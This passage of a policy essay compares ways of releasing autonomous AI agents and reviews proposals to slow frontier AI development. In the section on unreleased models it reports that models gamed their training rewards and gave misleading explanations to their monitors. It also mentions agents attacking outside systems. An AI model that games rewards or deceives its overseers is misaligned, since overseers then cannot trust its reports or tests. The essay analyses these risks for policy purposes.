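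Some researchers think the most independent agents should never be released, however long people prepare. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face argue that the risks to people increase as users give up control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that thousands of Soviet missiles were incoming and people averted disaster by checking other warning systems. They would allow more restricted agents, but not agents that can write and run code beyond the limits people set.

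If every developer followed that advice, there would be no final release and therefore no jump. But if only some did, the others could still release fully autonomous agents, and the restraint would mostly determine who supplied them. The advice is more practical for particular uses, such as weapons, where a government can enforce a permanent rule.

*The Agency Overhang* also warned of a jump in autonomy, without concluding that developers should hurry. Releasing agents early makes a later jump smaller, but it means accepting today's risks. That is a good choice if the early harms are small and people learn something from them that applies to stronger agents, but not if the agents aren't ready.

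### When is a larger step worse?

Suppose the harm from a release depends on how many times it doubles the length of the tasks agents can do alone. If every doubling adds the same harm, one jump of three doublings is no worse than several smaller steps to the same level. The single jump does more harm only if harm grows faster than the number of doublings, which could happen if a company's checks can handle a small change but fail under a large one.

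Let the rise come either in one step or in *n* equal steps, and let the harm from each step grow as its size to the power *k*. If people use the delay before a single release to prepare, and this removes a share *q* of the harm, the single release is safer when

$$1 - q < n^{1-k}$$

With four steps and *k* = 2, preparation has to remove more than three-quarters of the harm to make the single release safer. With *k* = 1.5, it has to remove more than half. With *k* = 1, any reduction in harm is enough.

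Nobody has measured *k* for agents, and it surely differs between tasks. The formula also leaves out what people learn between small steps, which favours gradual release, and the harm they avoid by waiting, which favours a hold. But it does show that the case for a hold needs evidence of what the preparation will accomplish, while the case for small steps needs evidence that large ones overwhelm people.

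Neither withholding autonomy nor releasing it gradually helps much if agents are dangerous at the level of autonomy they eventually reach. Amodei fears that in six to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Agents that could do this would be about as dangerous after ten small releases as after one. They might also do it from inside the company that developed them. Developers would need to reach that level more slowly or make the agents trustworthy first.

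### Proposals to slow development itself

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), many people at the leading companies accepted by July 2026 that they might need to slow down, but no laboratory could risk doing so alone. More than 1,200 employees had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to back an international framework for limiting the speed of AI development. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

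In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, companies and governments in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and those governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei wanted to give companies time to align and safeguard their models, and evaluators time to confirm that they had, but he did not ask anyone to halt training.

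In November, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. His five principles are risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a wider power to pace the frontier. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that regulators could block training and internal use as well as commercial releases if they judged the risks unacceptable.

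The speed limit most directly addresses the danger that AI Futures Notes describes. It would require a company that has trained a significantly more capable model to wait before using it to improve future models. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could increase substantially (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

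Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait. It has committed not to use a frontier-advancing model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training it (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Anthropic can still use the model for safety and security work during that time, and Amodei describes these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments (Parekh, 2026, in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*).

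This kind of wait doesn't require delaying public release. A developer could sell a model on the first day and let its own capabilities researchers start using it on the fifteenth, which is close to the order AI Futures Notes recommends. But Parekh reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers for detecting misuse improve. If that takes longer than the internal restrictions last, the gap between staff and public access will widen.

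Anthropic has also slowed some of its internal work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, it pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and delayed the first stage of training for the next one from November to January. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. The company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and Mathur reports that it is moving over 100 more employees to safety projects. These are Anthropic's own figures, but they describe specific work being done during the delays.

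### How much would the waits slow progress?

A 14-day wait costs a company less than 14 days of progress because its researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would let them work *r* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *w* days delays their results by

$$w\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)$$

days. If the new model makes research 25% faster, a 14-day wait costs 2.8 days, and a 90-day wait costs 18. If it doubles the speed of research, they cost 7 and 45.

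METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, The Straits Times reports. That speedup presumably comes from all the AI the company uses, so one new model probably adds much less than a doubling at present. The waits would have a larger effect if models did more of the research and each new model sped it up more.

Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, used a more detailed model to compare the effect on two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

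| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians and are very uncertain. Those for the longer wait also assume, generously, that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. By the same modelling, Anthropic's six-week delay in training postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low.

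The 14-day wait would therefore do little to slow AI development. Olle Häggström compares that development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow from 90 km/h to 85 when he should stop the car. Lifland is more positive, because even a short wait gives a company practice at determining which models count, keeping capabilities researchers away from them, and showing an evaluator that it did.

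The critics also want a different policy. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead over China allows, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems but considers even Anthropic's standards far too low for the superintelligence the company is racing to build. If the critics are right, a few extra weeks would make little difference to premise 4, because people would still not know how to make the final step safe.

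### Why laboratories might slow down

In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) says he believes that concern about safety motivates the campaign to slow AI progress, but he argues that a slowdown would also relieve several of the laboratories' business problems. Models have improved so fast that they have created overhangs, which a slowdown would reduce.

One factor is what Thompson calls the capability overhang. In March, he argued that agents worked best when the same company built both the model and the harness (or scaffold), and that this company would therefore earn more of the profits. He has since become less sure, because Microsoft uses its own harness with models from several suppliers, including open-weight ones, and because he managed to build a harness himself, with difficulty.

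A business that hasn't learned to use the current model has little reason to pay more for the next one. If progress slows, customers can learn to use the models they have, and exercised autonomy moves closer to latent autonomy without anyone loosening a limit. A laboratory could also use the time to improve its products instead of rushing to replace its models.

This is a reason to examine the companies' proposals carefully, but it doesn't refute them. A restraint that also makes commercial sense may last longer than one that only costs money, though it might end when the commercial advantage does. So far restraint has had real costs, at least by Anthropic's account. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as describing "costly delays" to internal and commercial launches.

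Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their companies can release their best models at all. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises an Axios report of 24 November, based on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions at the two companies. These people described models that learned to game their training rewards, and advanced internal systems that gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff disagreed about whether to keep future models internal, fix the problems, or stop training.

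Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds a possible compromise, in which companies offer the models only through particular business, scientific and mathematical applications. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The employees are anonymous, and worried employees may have been more willing to talk. But if their description is accurate, longer testing may not help much, because a model that can satisfy its monitors with a false explanation may also pass the tests required for its release.

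### Three release policies

Two quantities matter when comparing release policies: the stock of withheld autonomy and the size of each step. A developer can keep the steps small while the stock remains large. If latent autonomy doubles every *a* months, and a developer releases a model every *m* months after a delay of *d* months, then

$$\text{step} = 2^{m/a} \qquad \text{largest gap} = 2^{(d+m)/a}$$

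The step depends on how often the developer releases, and the gap depends on how often and how late it releases. Slowing development increases *a*, which reduces both the step and the gap.

Suppose the longest task an agent can do alone takes 1 hour at the start of the year, and that length doubles every four months. Customers may use all the autonomy of whatever model the company has released. The last row assumes that all developers work at half the usual speed.

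| Policy | Largest gap | Size of each step | Public level after a year | Internal level after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold for a year, then release | 8 times | 8 times | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Release every three months without delay | 1.7 times | 1.7 times | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Release every three months, six months late | 4.8 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 hours | 8 hours |
| Develop at half speed, release every three months | 1.3 times | 1.3 times | 2.8 hours | 2.8 hours |

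The third policy also releases autonomy in small steps, but with a permanent delay. After a year, the public has the same agents as under the half-speed policy, but the company's internal agents can handle tasks nearly three times as long. A regulator who examined only public products couldn't tell the two policies apart. If the developer then abandoned the delay, public agents would jump to the internal level. The half-speed policy leaves no such gap, but it requires a much greater slowdown than the waiting periods Amodei has proposed.

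A hold followed by a release works best when the danger has a specific remedy, people can carry it out before rivals catch up, and the company limits its own use in the meantime. Security flaws meet the first condition fairly well. If fixes for most of the serious flaws were installed by the end of a hold, that would be good evidence that the hold was worth a larger step in autonomy at release. If defenders were still finding flaws faster than they could fix them, or attackers already had an equivalent model, that would suggest the delay had gained little.

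Granting autonomy in small steps is better when problems appear only in ordinary use, start out mild, and are easy to reverse. Most approval limits on coding agents fit this description, since the agents' mistakes are often visible and recoverable. A developer could loosen approvals for randomly chosen groups of users and compare the harm per task. If harm rose sharply only where users received several new freedoms at once, that would support gradual release. If it rose just as much in groups that received the same freedoms one at a time, the problem would be the level of autonomy rather than the pace of release.

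Slowing development and release together is the best policy if companies can't control their unreleased models, or can't trust the tests they would use to decide when to release them. Evidence that models deceive their monitors would strengthen the case for this policy, as would further incidents in which internal agents attack outside systems. Tests that reliably predicted how agents behave after release would weaken it.

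It also needs other developers to take part. A laboratory working at half speed would fall six months behind an equal rival in a year. According to Mathur, Amodei says the leading American laboratories are often only a few months apart. A laboratory that slowed this much alone could therefore lose its lead within a year.

Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how to enforce a common slowdown. Amodei would let regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland prefers limits on how much computing power companies can use for AI research. Such limits would be cruder and would slow harmless research along with the dangerous kind. But inspectors could enforce them without deciding whether a particular model is safe, which would be a considerable advantage if the models can mislead their testers.
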